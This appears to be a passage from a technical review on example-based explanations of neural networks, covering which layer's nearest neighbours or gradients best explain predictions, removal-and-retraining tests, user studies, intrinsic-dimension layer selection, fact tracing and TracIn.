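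The same-class test measures label agreement, which is usually highest near the output, so it favours deep layers. Gradients have an even larger advantage, because computing an example's gradient requires its label. Their score of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that people would find the examples convincing.

Hanawa and colleagues defend the test by citing research in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. If a model correctly labels a cat and the explanation shows a dog, users may wrongly conclude that the model made a mistake. But if the model labels a dog as a cat, an explanation passes the test by showing a cat, even though a dog among the neighbours would have been a useful warning.

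Neighbours from an earlier layer could provide such warnings. On the ostrich-like images that Baldock and colleagues selected, ResNet18 was usually wrong while the neighbours at layer 4 were almost always right. But neighbours from earlier layers also disagree with many correct predictions. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and a middle layer's neighbours disagree with it on 8 of the 10 errors and 18 of the 90 correct answers. A user who checks every disagreement would find 8 errors in 26 images. Checking 26 random images would find about two or three, but 18 of the 26 warnings would still be false. At a layer as shallow as the first convolution, where neighbours disagree with most predictions on CIFAR-10, the warnings would be nearly worthless.

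### Deleting the neighbours and retraining

Passing all three tests would not show that the neighbours caused a prediction. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested this more directly. For 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they deleted the k nearest neighbours at the last layer, retrained from scratch, and recorded how the predicted label and the loss changed.

| Neighbours deleted | MNIST labels changed | CIFAR-10 labels changed | Average change in loss on CIFAR-10 |
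|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | −0.41 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | −0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | −0.34 |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | −0.53 |

The MNIST percentages correspond to between three and five images. The share of changed labels did not grow with k on either dataset, although deleting more neighbours should have changed more labels if the neighbours supported the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell on average and rose for only 30% to 33% of the images, so the retrained networks usually did better on an image when trained without its nearest neighbours. Something other than the deletion must have differed between the original and retrained networks.

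Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images contain enough information to make up for the deleted ones. This would explain why deleting twenty neighbours has no more effect than deleting one, but not why deleting one changes a fifth of the labels.

Random variation in training is a more likely cause, but its size is unknown without a control run. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, so two networks trained on the same data disagree on some inputs. Deleting one neighbour would account for about one percentage point of the changed labels if the networks disagreed on 20% of inputs, and about 16 points if they disagreed on 5%.

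Two other details suggest random variation. Whenever a label changes, either the original network or the retrained one is wrong, so their error rates on these CIFAR-10 images add up to at least about 20%. Networks that make this many errors probably have many borderline cases whose labels can change with any retraining. Yadav and Chaudhuri also deleted images chosen by estimated influence instead of distance, retraining only the last layer. This changed 19% to 23% of the CIFAR-10 labels, almost the same share as deleting neighbours, and again the share did not grow with k.

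### Better removal tests

Later experiments average over several retrained networks to reduce the effect of random variation. *Datamodels* fits a simple linear model that predicts a network's output on one test image based on which images were in the training set. It uses this model to choose a small set of training images to delete, then retrains several networks to check whether the networks misclassify the test image on average. Deleting fewer than 40 training images was enough to cause this for 20% of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, and deleting 250 or fewer was enough for about half.

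The competing methods for choosing images included nearest neighbours in a network's embedding space. Even the best of these methods needed over 600 deletions to reach the same 20% of test images. If carefully chosen sets must contain dozens of images to have this effect, a single neighbour is unlikely to have changed 21% of the labels in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment.

*TRAK* (2023) reports a similar gap for CLIP models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, the researchers deleted 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, then retrained the model ten times and averaged the results. The similarity between image and caption fell by 0.11 when they deleted the pair's nearest neighbours and by 0.36 when they deleted the examples chosen by TRAK, which estimates influence from gradients. By TRAK's estimate, the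 nearest neighbour of one pair, a picture of a polar bear, had weakened the association between that pair's image and caption.

In another experiment, *TRAK* measures the effect of deleting texts from a language model's training data. Accuracy on questions about a fact fell by 12% when the texts stating that fact were deleted, and by 34% when the texts that TRAK chose were deleted. A model can apparently learn a fact from texts that do not state it, for example by combining two other facts. Readers who want evidence for an answer may therefore need different examples from readers who want to know where the model learned it.

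A good removal test also needs a control group. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) compares deleting the 1,000 training images that have the highest estimated influence on an image generator to deleting 1,000 random ones. For a classifier, the random images should come from the same class as the neighbours, because deleting any 40 automobile images leaves the network with fewer automobiles to learn from.

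None of these experiments compares neighbours from different layers. Comparing 20 layers on 100 test images, with ten retrained networks for each combination of layer and image, would take 20,000 training runs before adding any controls. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes an approach that takes less computation. The researchers train image generators on known sets of example images, produce new images influenced by them, and check whether an embedding space ranks the true examples above random training images. One could test any number of layers this way without retraining the generators. Standard embeddings do well above chance, and the researchers train an extra layer on top of them to improve their rankings.

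### Do people judge similarity as the layers do?

Even neighbours with no influence on a prediction might help if people see why they are similar to the input. One way to choose a layer for this is to compare each layer's distances with people's judgements of similarity. But people can judge similarity in several ways. For example, a lemon resembles a yellow tennis ball in colour and shape, and a bunch of grapes in being a fruit.

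*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) discusses this problem for three public datasets. In the first, people see pictures of objects and pick the odd one out. The second collects similarity judgements for ImageNet photographs. The judgements in both depend on what the objects are as well as how they look. The third records how uncertain people are when classifying CIFAR-10 images, which measures how easily they confuse the classes. Because none of the three measures visual similarity alone, the layer that best matches one of them may not be the layer whose neighbours look most alike.

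In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), how well embeddings matched people's similarity judgements depended on the layer, and the match tended to peak just after the layers whose embeddings vary along the most dimensions. Embeddings of a photograph's caption sometimes matched the judgements better than those of the photograph itself. Captions leave out most colours and textures, so people were probably judging largely by meaning, which favours layers that represent categories.

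The best layer also depended on the subject matter when the researchers compared embeddings with brain activity. The layers that best matched brain areas responding to faces and bodies matched an area responding to places extremely poorly, and vice versa. A layer chosen to explain predictions about people might therefore explain predictions about landscapes poorly.

Even a high correlation with human similarity judgements would be weak evidence that a layer's nearest neighbours look right to people. Most pairs of examples in a typical dataset are very different, such as a dog and a truck, and a layer can score well by separating these pairs. An explanation depends on the order of the ten or twenty closest examples, which contribute very little to a correlation over all pairs.

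### What happens when people use the neighbours

User studies measure more directly whether neighbours help people. The largest one covered here, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), tested 709 people on either ImageNet photographs or photographs of 200 bird species. Participants saw a photograph and the model's label and confidence, then decided whether the label was correct. Half of the labels were wrong.

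The researchers found the neighbours by cosine similarity in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. The classifier chose each label by a vote among the 20 nearest, so the explanation included some of the examples that decided the label. Another group saw predictions from an ordinary ResNet-50 without any explanation. The researchers also tried a method that re-ranks the 50 nearest neighbours by comparing small image patches, with and without boxes marking the matching patches.

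| What participants saw | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, birds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Re-ranked neighbours without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| Re-ranked neighbours with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |

On birds, people who saw nearest neighbours caught 33% of the model's errors, compared with 41% for people who saw no explanation. The nearest-neighbour group rejected only 18% of the labels, although half were wrong. People who saw the boxes caught 53% of the errors, but they also rejected more correct labels than the group without explanations.

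The way the study presented the neighbours may have contributed to this. Participants saw up to five neighbours, all from the predicted class. If 11 of a bird's 20 neighbours belong to one species and 9 to another, the participant sees five birds of the first species and none of the second. Only the 55% confidence suggests that the vote was close. Such an explanation always passes the same-class test, even when the label is wrong.

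The groups saw different photographs and predictions, which Nguyen and colleagues warn may have affected the comparison with no explanation. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people did better with nearest neighbours than with no explanation. The effect of the boxes is easier to interpret because the explanations with and without them used the same method for choosing neighbours. The boxes raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on birds but made no significant difference on ImageNet, where most people already know the categories.

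Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, also tested boxes. They showed 163 people 24 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and, as attention checks, 8 that it had classified correctly. Each photograph came with a similar training image, and half of the misclassified photographs also had a box around the region that mattered most. Participants rated how correct each label was on a scale from 1 to 5.

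The main reported result is a difference between average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77, but these come from two different sets of photographs that both had boxes, so it does not show what the boxes did. Kenny and colleagues later analysed only the ambiguous photographs, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets, the box raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04, which they see as an improvement because the label is partly right. This is weak evidence, since they chose the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the examples themselves helped.

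### Typical examples can work better than near ones

The nearest examples are not always the most useful for spotting errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 English speakers to judge whether a network had correctly labelled handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Half of the 36 labels were wrong, and each digit came with three training examples.

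One group saw nearest neighbours, found using the network's activations multiplied by the output layer's weights. The other group saw examples chosen to be typical of the predicted class. The method for choosing these takes the pixel-by-pixel median of the class's training images and looks for examples that resemble it in the regions that matter most to the network.

People were more suspicious of wrong labels when they saw typical examples than when they saw nearest neighbours, giving those labels average correctness ratings of 2.49 and 2.83 out of 5 respectively. Their ratings of correct labels were almost the same, at 4.33 with typical examples and 4.35 with nearest neighbours. The difference for wrong labels makes sense, because the nearest neighbours of a misclassified digit tend to be odd-looking members of the predicted class, which make the error look reasonable.

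However, the typical examples do not explain the individual prediction. Ford and Keane's ranking formula compares each training image only with the class median, never with the input, so as written it would return the same three examples for every digit the network labels "4". These examples can help someone unfamiliar with the script check a label, but they contain no information about why the network chose it. Hubs also recur across many inputs, though unintentionally, but these examples come from the right class and look typical.

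The result suggests that people who check labels in an unfamiliar field may need different examples from people who want to understand the network. A layer that finds the closest match in shape or texture could make a wrong label more convincing. The penultimate layer may be little better, because neural collapse makes the choice of example within a class nearly arbitrary, so the example retrieved may not be typical.

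None of these three studies varied the layer. *FaCT* (2025) comes closest, with a survey that received 38 complete responses. The survey used 100 concepts from early layers and 100 from late layers of the FaCT version of DenseNet-121, an image network. Participants were told what makes a concept interpretable, then saw the ten images that most activate each concept. This varied depth, but the images were examples of a concept rather than neighbours of an input, and participants did not have to judge a prediction. A direct test would show every group the same inputs and predictions, but give each group neighbours from a different layer (shallow, middle or deep) or no neighbours. It would then count separately how often each group accepts correct labels and rejects wrong ones.

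### The case against explaining by example

Some researchers doubt that any choice of neighbours would be good enough. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that developers should avoid example-based explanations unless the model really is a nearest-neighbour classifier. For other models, he says, such an explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer. He adds four objections:

- People seem to dislike these explanations.
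- Distance is an unreliable guide to what matters.
- A few examples are too weak to justify a decision.
- The method needs access to training data, which may be private.

The evidence that people dislike explanations by similar cases comes mainly from studies of decisions about people. In a study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, participants judged them less fair than the alternatives. Dodge found the same with a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One participant objected that the model had compared the defendant with only 22 other people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, the explanation contradicted the prediction because fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label.

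Kenny and colleagues take the opposite view for images. They call example-based methods perhaps the most psychologically valid form of explanation, since one of the main theories of how people categorise objects is that they compare them with remembered examples. They also cite a study in which users strongly preferred explanation by example. Both sides may be right about their own cases, because comparing a defendant with 22 strangers raises a question of justice that comparing photographs of lemons does not.

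Whether explanations improve people's decisions matters more than which ones people prefer, and Dodge's case is stronger on this point. He cites a study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which examples persuaded people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their performance. The results of the bird experiment are consistent with this. However, rule-based explanations had the same persuasive effect in van der Waa's study, so the problem is not unique to examples.

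Using the neighbours to make the prediction, as a wrapper box does, answers the objection that they misrepresent the model. Nguyen and colleagues did this with little loss of accuracy, scoring 74.8% on ImageNet compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50. Yet people who saw these neighbours caught fewer of the model's errors on birds than people who saw no explanation. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still make people worse at judging it.

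The objection about distance applies to the choice of layer. Dodge points out that leaving out one feature can change the order of the neighbours, and that the same distance means more near the boundary between two classes than far from it. Changing the layer can also reorder the neighbours. No layer avoids this, but a user can be told which differences a layer tends to ignore, such as colour or the breed of a dog.

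The boundary is easier to deal with. Ford and Keane cite earlier research which found that examples near a class boundary are often more informative to people than the closest ones. A system could therefore show the nearest examples from both the predicted class and the runner-up. For the bird with 11 neighbours of one species and 9 of another, the user could then compare both species with the photograph.

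## Which layer should be used in transformers and language models?

The best layer of a transformer depends on what the model learned to output and on what the user wants from the neighbours. In published tests, the last layer did best for language models trained to classify texts. Middle layers did best when general-purpose language models were used to sort texts by meaning, and the shallowest layer did best at finding sentences that state a given fact. These tests ranked layers by task performance and did not compare how well neighbours from different layers explain a prediction.

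### One vector for each token

Every layer of a transformer outputs one vector per token, and attention lets each token's vector include information from other tokens. In an image, the tokens are usually small patches. A search for neighbours, however, needs a single vector for the whole input.

Most language models that generate text work from left to right, so each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token's vector because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) instead averages all the vectors, which makes it possible to compare sequences of different lengths. BERT, an older language model that processes text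 in both directions, places a special token at the start, whose vector can also summarise the whole text.

The effect of choosing between the average of the token vectors and the last token's vector depends on the layer. Before any attention, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average because they contain the same words. Their last tokens differ, but the last vector of the first sentence reflects little except the word "man", so its neighbours would be other texts that end in "man". In deeper layers, either method can distinguish the two sentences.

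A language model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the last token's vector at the deepest layer, so two texts can be close at that layer because similar words are likely to follow them. "My sister was born in" and "The treaty was signed in" could be neighbours, since a place or a year is likely to come next in both. The second text helps explain why the model continued the first with a year, even though it isn't about sisters or births.

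### When a few coordinates decide the neighbours

William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that in some language models, a few coordinates of the embeddings have far larger values than the rest. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues cite that work in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), where they correct for a similar problem in gradients.

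In a small example of how large coordinates affect cosine similarity, each embedding has three coordinates. The first is large and unrelated to the topic, while the other two encode the topic. Over the training set, the first coordinate has an average of 60 and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 40. The other two each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Text A has the same topic as the input, and text B has a different one.

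| Correction | Input | A | B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 2, 0) | (20, 2, 0) | (100, 0, 2) | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Centring | (40, 2, 0) | (−40, 2, 0) | (40, 0, 2) | −0.995 | 0.998 |
| Centring and rescaling | (1, 2, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Without a correction, both cosines are close to 1 and B ranks first, although it has the wrong topic. Centring, which subtracts each coordinate's average, doesn't help here because the first coordinate still varies far more than the others. It would be enough if that coordinate had nearly the same value in every text. Rescaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives all three the same spread and puts A first.

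Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, centre and rescale their embeddings before measuring Euclidean distance. But a coordinate containing only noise then counts as much as one that encodes the topic. If the model relies on a coordinate with large values, the neighbours found after rescaling may also misrepresent which examples the model treats as similar.

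### Finding a layer by its intrinsic dimension

Valeriani and colleagues propose a way to choose a layer without labels. It uses the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, which is the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify each embedding with little loss of information. For example, points along a curve in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate each point.

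The estimate needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the density of points is roughly constant over that small region, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows a known distribution:

P(μ ≤ x) = 1 − x⁻ᵈ

Here d is the intrinsic dimension. Half of the ratios should lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.02 for d = 32, so the distances to the first and second neighbours become more similar as d increases. With N points, the value of d that best fits the observed ratios is N / Σ ln μᵢ. Noise tends to inflate this estimate, so Valeriani and colleagues calculate it on a random quarter of their data, where it depends less on the sample size.

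Their procedure for choosing a layer works as follows:

1. Run a sample of inputs through the model and average the token vectors at every layer.
2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer and plot it against depth.
3. Find the first peak, which usually lies in the first third or so of the network.
4. Choose the layer after this peak where the intrinsic dimension reaches a relative minimum. If it levels off instead, choose a layer on the plateau.

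They tested this on ESM-2, a family of models that fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, and on iGPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. To check the chosen layers, they measured neighbourhood overlap with known categories, which were groups of distant relatives with similar structures for proteins and 300 ImageNet classes for images.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension at first peak | Intrinsic dimension after the peak | Share of neighbours in the same category |
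|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, three sizes | 20 to 32 | 5 to 7 | about 0.8 |
| iGPT, medium | 28 | 22 | 0.27 |
| iGPT, large | 32 | 22 | 0.35 |

In ESM-2, the share of relevant neighbours falls from 0.8 on the plateau to 0.4 at the last hidden layer, so using that layer, the usual default, would lose half of them. In iGPT, the share is highest about 40% of the way through the network. Valeriani and colleagues compare these models to a program that compresses a file and then unpacks it. The middle layers hold a compact description of the input, and the last layers recover the details needed to output exact pixels or amino acids.

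The layer the rule selects can still perform poorly. Even at the best layer of the large iGPT, about two thirds of the neighbours belong to the wrong class, while the output of ResNet152 reached an overlap of 0.83 in a test with the same number of images, classes and neighbours. The rule also requires a clear minimum, which the smallest iGPT lacked because it had no second peak. All the models tested were trained to predict parts of their input, so the results do not show that the rule works for transformers trained on class labels.

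Valeriani and colleagues report only a preliminary test on language. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension had three peaks and two minima across its layers. Neighbouring sentences shared the same sentiment most often at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the network.

### Does meaning appear at the peak or after it?

Cheng and colleagues studied language models more thoroughly, running 20-token sequences through five 32-layer models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When they shuffled the words, the intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer, which suggests that the peak itself depends on processing meaningful text.

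They then trained small classifiers on each layer's embeddings. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at judging sentence length, while their accuracy at detecting swapped words or an out-of-place word was at or near its maximum. Accuracy at classifying sentiment and toxic language also levelled off within the peak. In OPT, both the peak and these changes came late, which strengthens the evidence that they are linked.

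The accounts differ partly because of their methods, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on the last token's representation, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and compared nearest neighbours. In ResNet152, trained classifiers could identify the class at layers well before those where an image's neighbours reflected it. Similarly, information about meaning may become available here at the peak but dominate the distances only in later layers, once other differences have shrunk.

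Valeriani and colleagues' measure is more relevant for choosing neighbours, but they have much less evidence on language. We need not choose between the layers favoured by the two sets of results, because the classifiers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mostly stayed accurate after the peak. Another reason to prefer the later layers is that hubs get worse as the intrinsic dimension rises.

### Comparisons of layers since 2025

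*Layer by Layer* tested language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection that includes classifying, clustering and ranking texts. Intermediate layers usually beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. For most of the vision transformers in the study (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy on ImageNet instead kept rising towards the last layers. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch and did best in the middle.

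The paper attributes the advantage of middle layers to this kind of step-by-step prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and ESM-2 fill in hidden tokens instead, and their last layers also perform worse than earlier ones. A more general explanation is that the last layers specialise in whatever the model learned to output.

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from vision. Its model PE-core learned to match images and videos with captions, while AIMv2 learned to write captions. The paper compares the layers of these two models and DINOv2 on three tasks: tracking objects through a video, dividing an image into labelled regions, and estimating depth. Each cell gives the best layer's score, that layer's number in brackets, and the last layer's score. Higher scores are better for the first two tasks, and lower scores are better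 for depth.

| Model | Tracking | Labelled regions | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core, 50 layers | 56.8 (32), last 42.8 | 41.5 (44), last 38.6 | 0.249 (39), last 0.309 |
| AIMv2, 24 layers | 54.7 (13), last 29.3 | 41.6 (20), last 31.9 | 0.311 (16), last 0.326 |
| DINOv2, 40 layers | 58.5 (40), last 58.5 | 48.7 (37), last 48.4 | 0.279 (27), last 0.290 |

The best layer of PE-core varies from 32 to 44 depending on the task. Tracking is the task most similar to a neighbour search, because it matches patches between frames by their embeddings without any further training. It works best at layer 32, likely because of a change that Bolya and colleagues found in the layers after it. From layer 33 on, a few background patches become "global tokens" that every other patch takes information from, so a patch's vector no longer describes mainly its own part of the image. Tasks that train an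 extra network on top of the embeddings can still use the deeper layers.

Further training can also change which layer works best. Bolya and colleagues trained a copy of PE-core so that its last layer imitated layer 41 and matched object outlines from another model. The copy's last layer was its best for tracking objects, with a score of 61.5. A layer that worked well before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor choice afterward.

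Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measured how much the neighbours change between adjacent layers in 31 language models. Their score is the number of neighbours two layers share divided by the number that appear in either layer's list. In models that read from left to right, the score was 0.12 to 0.14 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, which is about the difference between sharing eight of ten neighbours and sharing seven. The exact choice of layer should therefore matter slightly less in the later part of these models. In models that read in both directions, the score was almost the same in both thirds.

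### Good embeddings are not necessarily good explanations

A high score on MTEB does not show that a layer's neighbours explain what the model did. Suppose a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A middle layer might retrieve "France's capital attracts many tourists", which is about the same topic and would help on a clustering task. But that sentence doesn't contain "Paris", so it doesn't directly support the prediction.

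For classifiers, the label agreement that Yadav and Chaudhuri measured tests the connection between the retrieved examples and the prediction. An equivalent test for a language model would store the embedding of every position in the training text with the token that follows it, then count how often the neighbours' next token matches the model's prediction. Deep layers would probably do best, because their embeddings are closest to the calculation of the next token, so the ranking of layers could be almost the reverse of the one from MTEB.

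### Neighbours for text classifiers

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) searched several layers instead of choosing one. They applied Papernot and McDaniel's method to two kinds of text classifier from before transformers became standard. In a convolutional network, they searched the convolutional layer and three fully connected layers. In a recurrent network that reads text word by word in both directions, they searched three recurrent layers and two fully connected layers. They took 75 neighbours at each layer and labelled each training example with the network's own prediction for it.

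On five tasks, including judging film reviews, the neighbours' accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original networks'. Wallace and colleagues then used the neighbours to find important words. They measured conformity, the share of neighbours with the predicted label, and recorded how far it fell when they deleted each word. For example, five layers give 375 neighbours. If 360 are positive for a full review but only 240 are positive without the word "great", conformity falls from 0.96 to 0.64, and "great" has an importance of 0.32.

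This method highlighted 3.7 words per review on average, compared with 5.8 when the researchers used the network's confidence in the same way. The shorter lists often looked more sensible, but the evidence is mostly examples. Wallace and colleagues also did not compare layers, so the results do not show which layers mattered.

Rajani and colleagues tested several ways to represent examples in BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tried averaging the token vectors, taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, and using other layers that earlier work recommended for capturing meaning. The start token's vector at the last layer worked best, and they searched only that layer. This fits the results for image classifiers, because the fine-tuned model predicts the label from that vector, just as a ResNet does from its penultimate layer.

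Their neighbours have unequal weights:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

Here dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i, and T controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. For squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when T is 1, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 when T is 10. The neighbours' prediction is the sum of their weighted labels. Rajani and colleagues used this prediction instead of BERT's only when BERT's confidence was low.

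To test whether the model depends on these neighbours, they deleted the training examples that appeared most often in neighbour lists and retrained BERT. Deleting the top 10% of 1,666 examples lowered performance by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for random deletions, averaged over three runs. They conclude that individual predictions are closely tied to their neighbours, but the experiment doesn't show this, because they deleted the hubs and measured performance over the whole test set.

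The neighbours were more convincing as a way to find problems in the data. For a sentence pair that BERT wrongly labelled a contradiction, the nearest training examples were contradictions that mentioned colours. A separate method confirmed that BERT gave weight to colour words. When Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training examples, a search based on disagreements between BERT and the nearest neighbour found 73% of them, and 84% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled.

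### Tracing a fact to its source

When a language model states a fact, a user may want to know which training text the model learned it from. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call this task fact tracing and built a test for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They chose facts that the model mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so the fine-tuning sentences that state those facts were the likely source.

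They compared the model's embeddings with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over all facts. For example, if the first correct sentence is ranked 1 for one fact, 2 for another and 4 for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58.

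| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Embeddings from mT5 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

BM25, which doesn't use the language model, outperformed the embeddings on real facts, even though the set-up favoured them. The embeddings had to rank only a selected set of candidates that included every correct sentence, while BM25's score is for the full collection. The embeddings worked best at the shallowest point in the network, right after the step that turns each token into a vector. Averages of the token vectors at that point mostly reflect which words a text contains, so the best embedding search was close to a search for shared words.

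On invented facts, however, the embeddings did better than BM25. Akyürek and colleagues had deliberately reduced the word overlap for these facts by writing each made-up name in four ways, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and rephrasing the relations between them. On average, 97% of the top ten results from the embeddings were correct, compared with 52% from BM25. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that BM25 finds far fewer correct texts after paraphrasing and can return a sentence that contradicts the query but uses the same words.

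BM25 has a more basic limit as an explanation because its ranking doesn't depend on the model. It ranks examples identically for a trained model and an untrained one, so it would fail Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test completely. It can find evidence for a statement but cannot show why a particular model made that statement.

Chang and colleagues found the same division in a much larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of training text. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The embeddings they compared came from Gecko, a separate model built for text search, so the results do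 not show which of the large model's own layers would have done best. The most influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained on more text.

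## Does the best layer change when attribution uses gradients instead of distances?

The best layer often changes. Distances between embeddings usually reproduce a trained classifier's predictions best when the embeddings come from its last layers. Gradients from the last layer have done poorly in the main tests on language models, and those from shallow or middle layers have done better. Researchers disagree about which of these to use, partly because their tests use different criteria for success.

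### How TracIn compares gradients

Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn, the simplest of these methods, in 2020. When a network trains on an example x, each step moves the weights θ a short distance against the gradient of the loss ℓ:

θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ(x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The same step changes the loss on another input x′ by about −η∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(x′), so the loss on x′ falls if the two gradients point in similar directions. TracIn adds up η∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(x′) over several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. The total is positive if training on x should have reduced the loss on x′, and negative if it should have increased it.

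The dot product over all weights is the sum of the dot products for each layer. Choosing a layer means keeping only that layer's part of the sum. Developers do this to save computation, since a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers usually kept only the last layer, often without saying so.

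### Why a shallow gradient can reflect meaning

Suppose a layer multiplies the incoming activations a by its weights W to give s = Wa, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The gradient for W then contains every product of a number in δ and a number in a, so the dot product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(x′) = (a · a′) × (δ · δ′)

The first factor compares the activations that enter the layer, which come from the layers before it. The second compares the gradients of each loss with respect to the layer's output, which are computed backwards through all the later layers. A shallow layer's gradient therefore contains information from deeper layers, unlike its embedding. If the layer processes several positions in a text, the sum has more terms, each with the same two kinds of factor.

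Word embeddings are the clearest case. The gradient of a language model's first layer can show how a text uses a word, but comparing the layer's vectors cannot, because a word gets the same vector in every text. In this invented example, all four texts contain the same word.

| Text | δ for the word | Cosine of the word's embeddings | Dot product of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (−1, 0) | | |
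| Similar use, same label | (−1, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Similar use, opposite label | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Different use, same label | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues found this pattern for the word "not" in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The dot product was 0.34 for two sentence pairs that had the same label and used "not" to say that someone didn't like something. It was −0.12 when the label was the opposite, and −0.05 when "not" was part of the phrase "not only", which negates nothing.

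At the output layer, a is the penultimate embedding and δ is the model's error, its predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. TracIn therefore scores a training example by the dot product of its embedding with the test example's, as a neighbour search could, multiplied by the similarity of their errors. If the model gives one training example's correct label a probability of 0.99 and another's 0.60, their errors are 0.01 and 0.40. With identical embeddings, the second example gets 40 times the score. Gradient scores therefore favour training examples that the model fits less well, while distances don't depend on how well it fits them.

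Neural collapse should make this worse. If all examples of a class have nearly the same embedding, the first factor is nearly constant within the class, and the ranking depends mostly on the errors. In a two-class task, the same few hard examples would rank first for every input with that label, much as hubs do. None of the studies below tests this explanation, but if it is correct, last-layer gradients have a disadvantage that shallower ones lack.

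### The case for the first layer

Yeh and colleagues blame a different problem, which they call cancellation. Many training examples can push a weight hard in opposite directions, so that it hardly moves. Each of them then gets a large influence score through a weight that did little to change the model. They measure this with a cancellation ratio:

C(W) = Σ_c G_c / Σ_c ΔW_c

For each checkpoint c, G_c is the learning rate times the length of each training example's gradient, summed over all examples. ΔW_c is how far the weights moved between that checkpoint and the next. If two examples change a weight by 3 and −2.9, the sizes of the changes add up to 5.9 but the weight moves by only 0.1, so the ratio G_c/ΔW_c is 59. If they change it by 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.

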